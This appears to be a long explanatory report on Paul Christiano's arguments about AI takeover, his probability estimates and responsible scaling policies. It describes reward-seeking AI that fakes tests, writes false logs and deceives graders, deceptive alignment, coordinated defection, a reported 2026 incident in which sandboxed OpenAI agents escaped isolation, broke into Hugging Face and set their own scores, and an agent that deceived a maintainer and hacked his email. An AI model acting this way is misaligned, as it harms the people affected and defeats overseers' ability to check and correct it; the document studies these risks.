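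People who can't judge an AI's decisions therefore have to judge and train it by results, as with the particle accelerator in his 2018 example. And since decisions happen too quickly for people to check, AI does most of the monitoring, including law enforcement. If all these systems wanted to remove people from power, he thought they would probably succeed. He told a surprised audience member that this was also true in his optimistic scenario, but that developers there wait to reach that point until they are confident AI would not try. He thought people would probably have been all right if every deep learning system had turned on them in February 2023.

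The argument depends on whether the systems would want to take over. Here, an AI "wants" a high score if it picks whichever actions it predicts will raise the score, whether or not it has feelings.

### An AI that wants a high score

In one route, training on results produces an AI that seeks the reward itself. Christiano gave a series of increasingly drastic ways in which such a system might cheat:

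- flatter or deceive the person who grades it
- write code that makes the grader's tests come out well when they should fail
- write false logs, so that errors don't show up later
- replace the program that engineers use to log in to a server, so that they can't find out what happened
- together with other systems, remove people from power, so that nobody can go back and lower the score

Each time developers catch a trick, they have good reasons to check more thoroughly, and each better check makes the next trick on the list worth trying. Christiano expected AI to try some of the smaller tricks and then learn that half measures fail, rather than work steadily down the list. For a system that cares about its final score, every trick that people later discover and punish is a mistake, and only the last trick on the list is safe from discovery.

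A model penalised for cheating can learn to stop or learn to cheat only when nobody will notice. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and its graders catch 80 of them. The developers penalise those 80, and in the next round the graders catch none. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have kept the 20 tricks that worked. The graders' record and the scores used in training would look the same in both cases. Christiano said it was unclear which outcome training would produce. In 2026 he no longer had to treat this as hypothetical, and 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures reports that models "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop".

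Someone at the workshop proposed that AI should treat each score as evidence about what people want, rather than as its goal. The idea has a long history in alignment research, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has built much of his work on it. Christiano was interested in training methods that avoid the problem, but pointed out that designers would have to decide what the AI initially believes about people's wishes and how it should interpret the evidence. If they get either wrong, the AI can still become confident in a mistaken view of what people want.

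### An AI that behaves well as a disguise

The other route is deceptive alignment. Training might produce an AI that cares about something unrelated to its task. Christiano's examples were a number stored in a particular place, its own survival, and paper clips. The AI realizes that training would change it if it performed badly, so it performs well and keeps its goal, but it would prefer to take over if it ever could.

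| | An AI that wants reward | A deceptively aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | A high score that nobody corrects later | Something its developers never chose |
| Why it usually behaves in training | Good work is often the easiest way to score well | A low score would lead training to change its goal |
| When defecting pays | Whenever it can cheat unnoticed, even in small things | Only when it can expect to get away with it for good |
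| What would reveal it | Small cheats in tests and in use, until training teaches it to hide them | Its internal workings, or a test that it takes for reality |

Developers should therefore have a much better chance of catching reward-seeking early than deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has no reason to cheat on a programming exercise, so judged only by its behaviour, it looks like an excellent employee. This is why Christiano's research looks for explanations of what happens inside a network. A convincing fake opportunity might also expose such a model, but creating one gets harder as models improve. He said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

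Christiano thought the two routes were connected, and that together they made trouble more likely than either would alone. In the talk, he presented both as plausible but did not claim that either was very likely. He distinguished between them again that October, when Patel interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Why they would defect together

In the world Christiano described, one misbehaving AI would not matter much, because many others would oppose it or alert people. He worried that the most capable systems would all have the same flaw because developers had produced them the same way. Each would behave well while takeover was impossible, and they would all get the opportunity at once.

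He compared the situation to a human revolt. A system that expects the others to stay loyal would be foolish to rebel, because they would crush it, but loyalty is no longer the safe choice if it expects them to join. A war could shift the systems' expectations toward revolt by making it harder for people to notice strange events and respond. A few systems could also cause the shift if they judged the moment right and started behaving oddly, because the others would see this as a sign that people were losing control. The systems might also tell one another directly.

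A change in one system can decide whether a revolt spreads, as shown by an example adapted from Mark Granovetter, who used it in 1978 to explain why similar crowds behave so differently. Suppose each of 100 AI systems will join a revolt once enough others have, and the number required ranges from 0 for the first system to 99 for the last. The first system starts, the one that requires one other joins, then the one that requires two, and so on until all 100 have joined. But if the system that required one other requires two instead, nobody follows the first. The two groups would look the same in almost any test, so a developer who examined the systems one at a time could not tell a stable group from one in which a revolt would spread.

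Christiano expected that if the problem was real, people would get warnings from fairly compelling demonstrations in the laboratory and strange incidents outside it. But he doubted that people would act on them. He said that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family over a bad rating, he would love everybody to give up on language models, but he guessed that they wouldn't.

Christiano was more worried that developers would respond by training against whatever they had caught. An audience member asked whether AI might take over one country, such as North Korea, before the rest. He said he would be surprised, and that it would take no imagination to see what such an event meant. But people would be tempted to give AI the episode as an example of what not to do, and the AI might learn that a takeover has to be bigger.

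### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

The strange incident came three years later, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) traces the break-in back to May, when OpenAI was training a model to cooperate with other agents and to keep trying when a problem seemed impossible. Some of its tasks really were impossible because they required internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide.

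Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. Almost the only thing the agents could reach was a shared service for downloading software. According to One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, one agent tried and failed to get onto the internet through this service, but its attempt left a file behind. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another in such files, and began asking for help and sharing discoveries. OpenAI later rebuilt the service after a separate security problem. This erased the messages, but the people who rebuilt it had not understood what the agents were using the files for.

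Testing resumed in July with a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, some of them impossible, and the agents rediscovered the trick. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she and other outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had formed large teams, and about 700 of them worked on the attack. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had launched several helpers.

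The investigation by METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They had already found ways to produce correct answers without solving the exercises, and were preoccupied with whether the grader would also inspect their records and reject answers they had got by cheating. Early accounts, including Astral Codex Ten's *The Huggingface Incident*, had supposed that the model was looking for the answer key.

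Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents had access to Hugging Face's main systems from 11 to 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. By then, agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's internal systems. In Christiano's account, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), this took less than a week and the agents then gave themselves high marks.

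This last part matters most to his argument and has the least independent support. Patel notes that METR and Redwood investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, but not what the agents did inside OpenAI. The public has only OpenAI's own report on that. OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure, but nobody outside the company has checked what the agents were trying to achieve when they took over its systems.

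### How close it came, in his view

Christiano sees the incident as most of a takeover attempt on a small scale. The agents found that cheating was the quickest way to do well and realised that they would lose marks if somebody noticed. They extended their access to gather information about the people and systems that judged them, and ended up in control of their own scores. In his first Toronto lecture, Christiano called this an escalating conflict between people and the AI they build. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, two escalations were missing, as the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

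Another test gave him an example of AI treating people as obstacles. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude put malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second persona that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the change was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

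So one of the missing escalations had already happened, but in a different model, on a different task and without 700 collaborators. The example would also be weaker if the agent had assumed the maintainer was part of the exercise, and Christiano says models often detect when somebody is testing them. No public example shows an AI with the goal of taking over completely.

OpenAI says its models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. *The Huggingface Incident* lists some facts that support a less alarming reading: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual restrictions for the test, and the company may have built a poor sandbox. The post replies that a misaligned AI was always going to be one that did what somebody told it to do, in a way that person never imagined. That reply is right about the reward-seeking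 route, which requires no malice. In 2023 Christiano had described exactly this behavior, an agent breaking into another company to protect its test results. But because some restrictions were off, the incident shows less about the products people use.

The incident also gives some support to his claim that AI systems would defect together, since hundreds did. But they were very similar agents with the same task and a shared message board, and about 500 of the 1,200 stayed out of the attack. Models trained separately by rival companies for different jobs would have much less in common.

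Some strange AI behaviour fits neither of his two routes. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The agent had no obvious score to gain by doing this. OpenAI thought the cause might be training that teaches models to resist instructions hidden in documents, but said it was uncertain.

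### From a better score to power over people

Christiano asks what the same kind of failure would look like with the AI systems of 2028. Such systems could find that people were the largest remaining threat to their scores. They would then have reason to reduce the chance of interference, which would be easier if they had already hacked whatever people rely on and people were distracted. They might take over a company, spread over the internet, absorb other companies and find human allies, with each gain making the next easier. He told Patel that a similar incident with a much later model, a "GPT-10", could be hard for humanity to recover from. A company that had lost control of its own systems might not be able to afford to undo the damage.

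This is the weakest part of his account. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, suspects that many people stop agreeing with Christiano here. He also gives the argument for it, which is that on a hard enough task, the best way to get a high score is to take over the grading. If people would object, the AI has to deal with them too, perhaps by quietly compromising the whole company, and it might go on to seize control of the world just to protect what it has already taken. Mowshowitz then lists ways the story could end better.

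An AI that gets its reward may then lose interest, depending on how long it cares about the score. Training scores a model on each task and then adjusts it, but doesn't reward it for keeping a score safe a year later. An AI that cares about its score only until the adjustment needs to control the grader only briefly. Christiano allowed for this in 2023, when he said that an AI that wanted to control a computer for 30 seconds would cause small, odd failures that people could learn from.

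Each OpenAI agent had a limited budget of text and ended when that ran out, yet the agents left information that could help others. They might have cared about more than their own scores, or this might equally have been a habit, as OpenAI was training the model to cooperate.

An AI might want reward in some broader sense. The outcome could be excellent if it wants the approval people would give with full knowledge. Christiano fears the case where it wants as many high scores as possible for as long as possible.

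**The AI declines because of the consequences or the risk.** An AI that refuses because people would get hurt may go on refusing when it is stronger. But if it refuses because it would probably fail, it is behaving as Christiano's theory predicts, and its good behaviour now is no evidence that it will behave well later.

**The AI uses its hacked scores to shape its own training.** Researchers call this gradient hacking. The model decides what it will become by choosing what to reward. The result might be an improvement, as Mowshowitz says, but people would have lost the ability to decide, and they would have to trust a model that had just deceived them.

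**People notice in time.** This happened in July, eight days after the break-in began. The agents were not especially good at hiding, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. People would also have to respond effectively, and Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are good enough for that.

These endings show that a single incident could stop short of takeover for many reasons, but not that every incident will. If each serious incident had a one-in-20 chance of leading to takeover and developers learned nothing in between, the chance of takeover over 20 incidents would be about 64%. Developers do learn, but how much that helps depends on whether they fix the cause or only teach their models to avoid detection, which leads back to the question that Christiano couldn't answer in 2023.

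### What AI would have on its side

In his 2023 scenario, AI is powerful because people have already put it in charge of factories, armies and the police. In his 2026 scenario, they won't have done that on anything like the same scale within the six to 12 months that worry him now. AI would have to overpower institutions it doesn't yet run, so he needs to explain how it could.

In his second Toronto lecture, Christiano argued that the billions of superhuman systems he thought possible within four years would think far faster than people and pursue their goals relentlessly. BetaKit reports that he thinks AI is already good at complex cyberattacks on companies and governments, and that he expects it to become able to manipulate people, create new weapons, and take control of robots and other physical infrastructure. As in 2018, he also saw a risk in not using such systems while rivals do.

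Cyberattack is the best supported of these, since the agents at OpenAI needed no special equipment or human help to break into another company. Robots are the weakest over a short period, because most robots in use are arms bolted to a factory floor and software alone can't produce more of them. Patel seems to have had a similar worry, since he and Christiano spent about 23 minutes of their November interview on whether superintelligence could learn from the real world and cope with how it differs from a simulation. According to Patel's notes, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could leave people with little chance of competing with or controlling it.

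The takeover he describes may not require robots, because AI could persuade or pay some people to do physical work for it. In the second lecture he said that an AI trying to undermine human control could "recruit human allies or … play off humans with conflicting goals". Plenty of people would have reasons to cooperate, such as officials who want an advantage over a rival country or managers of a company whose revenue depends on the system. Some would not know they were helping an AI.

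AI would also need people for some time to run power stations and make chips, so killing them early would be risky for it. This fits his definition of takeover, which is about who makes the decisions and doesn't require anyone to die. But he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition, if people could not keep the environment habitable.

### Why not switch it off?

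A misbehaving program is easy to disconnect when it runs in one building and everyone agrees that it is misbehaving. But companies sell access to their leading models through several large cloud services at once, which together use a substantial share of the world's AI chips. To switch off such a model, a government would have to interrupt services that businesses, hospitals and its own departments rely on. It would have to act on evidence that its officials might be using the same AI to help them read.

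Christiano put more weight on confusion. Gibbs quotes him imagining a government that takes dramatic steps to reassert control. An ordinary person could not tell whether the trouble came from AI, from a government abusing AI or from technology companies abusing it. All three would be plausible, and an AI could encourage whichever explanation divided people most. Opponents of the government would have good reasons to resist an emergency shutdown even if no AI had spoken to them.

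This argument is convincing about a late shutdown but much less so about an early one. Leading models need large numbers of specialised chips, mostly in data centres whose locations are well known, so an escaped copy could not hide on home computers. A government that acted while the trouble was confined to one company would very probably succeed. But somebody would have to recognise the trouble at that stage, and in early July 2026 OpenAI's own staff wiped out the agents' first message board without realising what it was.

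## How likely, and how soon, did he say a takeover is?

In September 2026 Christiano put the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. In November he said the one-year risk was closer to 10% than 1%, and that takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He thinks the danger has grown and come closer. But few of these figures can be compared directly with each other or with those he gave in 2023, because he was estimating several different events, over different periods and on different conditions.

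### The figures

Two of his 2023 figures come from the Bankless podcast, and Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quotes both. He broke his estimate into parts the same month in his post *My views on "doom"*. A LessWrong post, *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, lists the parts and charts how they overlap. The 4% and 15% come from his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*.

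In 2023, Christiano told Patel there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around a star that captures most of its energy. Such AI would be far more capable than AI that can do an office job. He added that he had worked out these numbers months earlier and had not revisited them.

| Date | Where | Event | Figure | Time span | Condition |
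|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours Podcast | One developer gains a lead big enough to dominate everyone else | About 1 in 4 | None given | None given |
| Dec 2021 | AXRP | Average loss to humanity's potential from failing to align AI | 10% or 20% | None given | None; allows for the chance of success |
| Dec 2021 | AXRP | AI does most human work much faster, then takes over most jobs | 5–10%; 25%; 50% | 10; 20; 40 years | None given |
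| Apr 2023 | Bankless | AI takeover with many or most people dead | 10–20% | None given | None given |
| Apr 2023 | Bankless | "Doom" of any kind | Up to 50% | Shortly after human-level AI | None given |
| Apr 2023 | *My views on "doom"* | Takeover by AI that people build | 15% | None given | None given |
| Apr 2023 | *My views on "doom"* | Takeover by later AI that AI builds | 7% | "Some day" | The AI that people build does not take over |
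| Apr 2023 | *My views on "doom"* | Most people die | 20% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | None given |
| Apr 2023 | *My views on "doom"* | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 46% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | None given |
| Oct 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | 15%; 40% | By 2030; by 2040 | None given |
| Sept 2026 | Statement on joining the board | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4%; 15% | 1 year; 3 years | "All-things-considered" |
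| 9 Nov 2026 | First Hinton Lecture | AI takeover | Something like a coin flip | None given | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | 1 year | None given |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | AI takeover | Significantly more than 10% | 1 year | Full speed, no precautions that slow developers much |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 | 1 year | Developers do not slow down |

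The 2018 figure is about one developer dominating everyone else, and that developer might have perfectly obedient AI, so it is not an estimate of AI takeover. The 10% or 20% he gave Filan is the average share of humanity's potential lost across all outcomes, including those in which alignment succeeds, rather than a probability. Christiano thought the worst possible failure would destroy close to 100% of that potential. An average loss of 15% could therefore mean a 15% chance of total failure, or a 30% chance of a failure that destroys half of it.

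### Takeover, death and a ruined future

People can survive a takeover in Christiano's sense. Speaking to Filan, he compared it to being a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can never work out whom to hold responsible. He thought humanity would probably drift into that position without pushing back very hard. If people tried to turn the machines off, he expected violence, and he expected that by default AI would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

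Most people could also die without a takeover, for example in a war fought with new weapons. And people could stay alive and in charge and still ruin the future, by creating a permanent dystopia, say, or making commitments they can't undo. The 2023 post gives 22% for takeover, 20% for the death of most people and 46% for a spoiled future. These overlap, so adding them up would count some outcomes twice. Separated, they look like this:

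| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die in some other way | 9% |
| No takeover and most people live, but humanity spoils its future | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The division is a little rough, because Christiano counted only deaths within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, while 7 percentage points of the takeover risk were for takeovers after that. Still, he evidently thought a takeover was about as likely to spare most people as to kill them.

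This breakdown also explains why he could tell Bankless both 10–20% and 50-50 in the same conversation. The smaller figure was for a takeover that kills many or most people, which the post puts at 11%. The larger was for "doom", which is close to the post's 46% for all kinds of ruin combined. The Independent put the larger figure in its headline, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, and described the danger as the destruction of humanity. The post put the chance that most people die, which is short of everyone dying, at less than half that figure.

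More than half of the 46% involves no takeover. Christiano included so many other outcomes because he expected events to speed up. The Independent quotes him as imagining about a year between AI that is "a pretty big deal" and accelerating change, so that many problems would "feel like AI problems" because they came so soon after AI. He had earlier told Filan that if a nuclear war that would have taken centuries to arrive comes within a few years, people will blame AI for it, much as they could blame the Industrial Revolution for nuclear war in general.

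The 15% for other kinds of ruin is the hardest to picture. Christiano told Filan he feared that people would reach the wrong conclusions about what they want once machines did most of the thinking. A society that makes this mistake will be content with the result, and nobody outside it can point out the mistake and let it try again.

He hasn't publicly updated these other parts since. In 2026 he talked mostly about takeover, so the even odds he gave then aren't directly comparable to his 50-50 estimate from 2023. If takeover alone has a 50% chance, and ruin by other routes is as likely without a takeover as it was in his 2023 numbers (24 in 78), the total chance of a ruined future would be about 65%. He has not endorsed this calculation, which relies on his old numbers.

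Reporters also conflated takeover with extinction in 2026. He wrote in September that people could lose control of AI and that, if they did, most of them "could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presented this as a warning about extinction. In Toronto he distinguished the two, saying that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

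In the first lecture, Christiano said that an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room, which doesn't fit well with his other numbers. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so if he meant over a lifetime, their chance of being killed by AI would have to be at least 25%. In 2023 he put the chance of most people dying at 20%. A 50% chance of takeover, with a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people, would give 25%, but he made the remark just after allowing for realistic policy responses, which he expects to lower the risk. The remark is easier to defend if he meant the next few years, because a healthy 40-year-old has well under a 1% chance of dying from all other causes within three years. The lecture doesn't make clear which he meant.

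### From September to November

Christiano has given 15% as his estimate of two different risks. In 2023 it was the chance that people ever build AI that takes over, and in September 2026 it was the chance of losing control within three years. He also says that much of the risk lies beyond three years, so his overall estimate must now be higher than 15%, but he hasn't said how much higher.

Christiano's one-year estimates from September and November 2026 are the most comparable, since both are for roughly the same event. The first was 4%, and the second was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He told Patel that AI's research results and the news from Anthropic had changed his views in the meantime.

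The size of the change is less certain. In ratio terms, 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%, because 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. Christiano wrote in 2023 that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Taken literally, that means a scale with steps of about threefold, such as 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. On that scale, the September figure rounds to 3%, and the November figure is at most one step higher.

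The phrase "all-things-considered" adds another uncertainty. Some researchers in his field use it for an estimate that gives weight to the views of well-informed people who disagree, rather than one based only on their own reasoning. In Toronto he used it for an estimate that accounts for how governments and companies would likely respond. If he meant it in the first sense in September but gave Patel his own view in November, part of the rise from 4% to 10% comes from a change in what he was estimating.

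### Two sums

Christiano put the risk at 15% over three years and 4% in the first. That leaves about 11.5% for the other two together, or 5.9% for each, where each year's risk applies only if the previous years have passed safely. Spread evenly, the risk would be 5.3% a year. So in September he expected the danger to rise somewhat after the first year, but not to peak suddenly.

If he raised only the first year's risk to 10% and kept his estimates for those later years, the three-year risk would be about 20%. That may be what he meant in Toronto by a "high risk" within three years, a period for which he gave no percentage. The figure would be higher if the same news also raised his estimates for the later years, as it probably did.

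Christiano told Patel that there was about a 10% risk of takeover within a year and about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. Dividing 10% by a third suggests about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrived within the year.

But the one in three applies only if developers do not slow down, while the 10% already includes the chance that they take precautions. Christiano said the risk without a slowdown was "significantly more" than 10%. If that means 15%, dividing by one in three gives 45%, and 20% would give 60%. So 30% is too low, as long as a takeover within the year would require superintelligence.

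Christiano's estimates of a 10% risk of takeover overall and a 20% risk if developers go at full speed are consistent. For example, if there is a 40% chance that developers go at full speed, and a 60% chance that they slow down and face a risk of about 3%, the two cases contribute 8 and 2 percentage points, for a total of about 10%. The 40% and 60% are only illustrative, because Christiano didn't state how likely developers are to slow down.

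AI short of superintelligence might also be able to take over, perhaps by spreading through important computer systems during a crisis. Some of the risk would then not depend on superintelligence, and the true quotient would be lower than 45% or 60%. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises the risk as more than 10% if developers don't slow significantly. That is correct, but a reader who sees only the summary could take 10% as the full-speed figure and calculate a quotient of 30%.

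The coin-flip estimate has a stricter condition than either of the others. In the lecture, Christiano was imagining developers who build AI "as quickly as we can in the easiest way we can", which presumably rules out safety work that adds time or effort. He gave no time frame for this estimate. Myle (2026) turned it into a three-year risk in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, probably because Christiano had mentioned three years a few minutes earlier.

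### How soon

His forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed much more than his estimates of the danger. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 25% chance that within 20 years AI would be speeding up most human work and taking over most jobs. In 2023 he gave a 40% chance that by 2040 there would be AI able to build a Dyson sphere. Any AI able to do that could surely also do most jobs, so his estimate for the easier achievement must have risen from 25% to at least 40% in under two years, even though the deadline was a year earlier.

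His forecast has changed even more since 2023. A 15% chance by 2030, spread evenly over the years that remained, is between 2% and 3% a year. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within the next year at one in three. The two forecasts are for different capabilities, and the newer one assumes that developers don't slow down, but neither difference comes close to explaining a tenfold increase.

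He had also told Filan that his best guess was one to five years, perhaps three, for the whole economy to go from AI that doubles people's productivity to AI that makes them obsolete. If the same interval applied to AI research alone, and began in October 2026, when Anthropic reached about twice its earlier pace, it would end between late 2027 and late 2031. His one-year warning is at the early end of that range, so he could have given it in 2021 with the same view of the final stage, had he known when that stage would begin.

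Christiano has spoken of even shorter periods. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. This covers more than takeover, since an engineered disease could kill huge numbers of people without AI taking control.

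Mother Jones calls a takeover by the following May an outlier view even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away. The magazine also reports that an OpenAI study published in November, using a metric similar to METR's main public one, found only a small increase in how fast the company's models were improving. If Anthropic is the exception, there is less reason to expect superintelligence across the industry within a year, but a single company whose research speeds itself up would be enough for Christiano's scenario.

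### Opinions with percentages

Christiano does not claim to have calculated these estimates, and in Toronto he acknowledged that one person might say 10% and another 90%. In the 2023 post he wrote that only his 15% estimate for takeover by AI that people build had much to do with his day job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that. He also warned that his numbers could change from day to day without any new evidence.

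Christiano said in September that his percentages show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. A critic could reasonably object that precise-looking numbers make a guess sound like a measurement, but the press coverage supports his use of them. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported the "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term" but left out the percentages. A reader of that article could easily believe that Christiano thought disaster more likely than not, when he had put the chance of no such disaster within a year at 96%.

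Wording has also misled readers in the opposite direction. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complained that researchers often mention only the low end of what they believe, and that people then remember the lowest number. The commenter's example was the original draft of *What failure looks like*, which they said had led journalists to conclude that Christiano thought a sudden or violent takeover fairly unlikely.

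The better objection is that people soon repeat figures without the conditions attached to them. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported that many people would probably die in the near future, though Christiano had not said when his listeners would die. 24 Kanal's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026), relying on Futurism, credited him with an estimate of about 20% that misaligned AI would kill, enslave or otherwise harm people within a year. Neither his September statement nor his answer to Patel contains that figure. It would fit his "significantly more" than 10% for the full-speed case, but it shouldn't be counted among his estimates until somebody finds it in his own words. Christiano makes such mistakes more likely by changing the event, period or condition nearly every time he gives an estimate.

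Another researcher who wrote down a similar list of probabilities found that many were close to Christiano's, and suspected that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. Two people can both give 20% and disagree about nearly everything behind that figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed Christiano's 10–20% with other people's figures, at least one of which was for a somewhat different question. Christiano's estimates are more useful when he breaks them into parts, as he did in 2023, because a reader who thinks war is a bigger danger than takeover can then see where they disagree with him.

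### Whose interests the numbers serve

Christiano's own figures give little support to the suspicion, relayed by Infobae, that urgency helps safety organisations raise money. He was already known for an estimate of 10–20% in early 2023, before the Bankless interview made news, and in September 2026 he chose to publish 4%, which is too low to be much use in fundraising.

The suspicion is more plausible if it doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating. People who think the risk is high tend to work for organisations that study it, and donors who agree fund those organisations, so most of the experts whom reporters call will be worried. Mother Jones describes these experts as a small world and notes that Christiano and Cotra, who works at METR, are married. When Christiano, Cotra and METR all find the pace of AI alarming, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three strangers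 would be. These ties don't make them wrong, but are a good reason to want more of the evidence in public.

A related charge is that talk of dangerous AI is marketing for the companies that build it. Mowshowitz replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage their employees from discussing the risk, and that the most worried employees often feel they have to resign before they can speak. This is a fair answer about the companies, but it doesn't address nonprofits. 24 Kanal suggests that a person who warns about a danger first may escape blame for it. That would be more plausible if Christiano had not included OpenAI in his criticism of the industry.

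### What a quiet year would show

Christiano thought there would most likely be no takeover by November 2027, so that outcome would not make him wrong. Suppose someone finds two forecasters equally credible, one who gives a 10% chance of a takeover within a year and one who gives 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the chance that the first is the better judge falls only from 50% to about 48%. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody able to compare the forecasts.

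The forecast of superintelligence is a better test. If someone began equally confident in Christiano and a sceptic who gave it 3%, a year without superintelligence would lower their confidence in Christiano from 50% to about 41%. That is still a modest drop, but each further year would add to it, and people could see earlier whether AI had taken over most research at any company. However, his forecast assumes that developers don't slow down. If they do, as he wants, a year without superintelligence will be very weak evidence about whether he was right.

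## What did he say about responsible scaling policies and pausing?

In 2023 Christiano thought AI companies could defend building larger models if they had said in advance what would make them stop. By November 2026 he wanted them to immediately stop improving their algorithms. In the meantime Anthropic, the first company to publish such a promise, had withdrawn the part about stopping.

### A threshold, a test and a promise

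A responsible scaling policy sets the protections an AI model needs based on what the model can do. According to the 2025 talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR formulated the idea in early 2023 with advice from Christiano and others. When Patel asked Christiano to introduce it in October 2023, he listed what a developer should write down: the threats it worries about, the abilities it will measure, the results that would show a threat is real, and what it will do in response. If a developer has promised to secure a model and finds that it can't, it pauses until it can.

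Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. One of its thresholds concerned autonomy, and the company described the test in its 2024 report on the Claude 3 models. The safeguard concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic's early autonomy threshold |
|---|---|
| Threat | A model that can copy itself and keep running without help from people |
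| Test | Five hacking and programming tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm |
| Threshold | The model succeeds at least one time in ten on at least half of the tasks |
| Safeguard | Criminals are unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and a state could do so only at significant expense |
| Promise | The company pauses scaling until the safeguard is in place |

The test is meant to warn the company some time before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted to set the threshold so that a truly dangerous model would need about six times as much effective computation as one that just reached it, and it planned to test again after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the threshold could therefore be scaled up fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level. But that margin depends on the company knowing how ability grows with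 computation, and Christiano thought a single new model might go from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a human.

### What a company should be ready for

Christiano told Patel that the models of 2023 didn't need much care. GPT-4 could do real harm, but he saw little danger of catastrophe from it. He mainly wanted companies to keep checking whether that was still true and to know what they would do when it wasn't.

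Patel asked about a company one generation away from a human-level model that could set off an intelligence explosion. Christiano first said the weights should be secure against theft by the model or outside attackers and leaks by employees, even if all three worked together. He also said a couple of employees shouldn't be able to change how the model behaves or use it in ways the company forbids.

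Patel was more curious about the danger from the model itself, with no thief or rogue employee involved. Christiano replied that a company's internal controls have to withstand its models as well as its staff. If they do, and the weights are secure, the company has mostly dealt with the risk of having the model on its servers. Most of the remaining risk comes from using the model. Customers might use it in so many places that AI could easily cause a catastrophe if it tried. Before such a wide release, he wanted an analysis that put a limit on the probability that all the systems would someday do something very harmful together.

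He thought securing weights was more straightforward than preventing a takeover by the company's own AI, because everyone can see what securing weights involves and why it matters, while preventing a takeover needs science that nobody has yet. He wanted companies to secure the weights early because a theft undermines all the other precautions, and he said that without this groundwork a company has no "possibility of applying the brakes". He made that remark in passing in 2023, but by 2026 it was central to his argument. Internal controls also mattered sooner than the conversation suggested, as OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's own systems in July 2026.

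Christiano was unsure about one threat, AI that automates AI research. He said that Anthropic's policy treated the autonomy test as an early warning for several dangers, which let the company postpone deciding what to do about this one. His 2026 warnings are mostly about automated AI research, which he and Anthropic had left for later.

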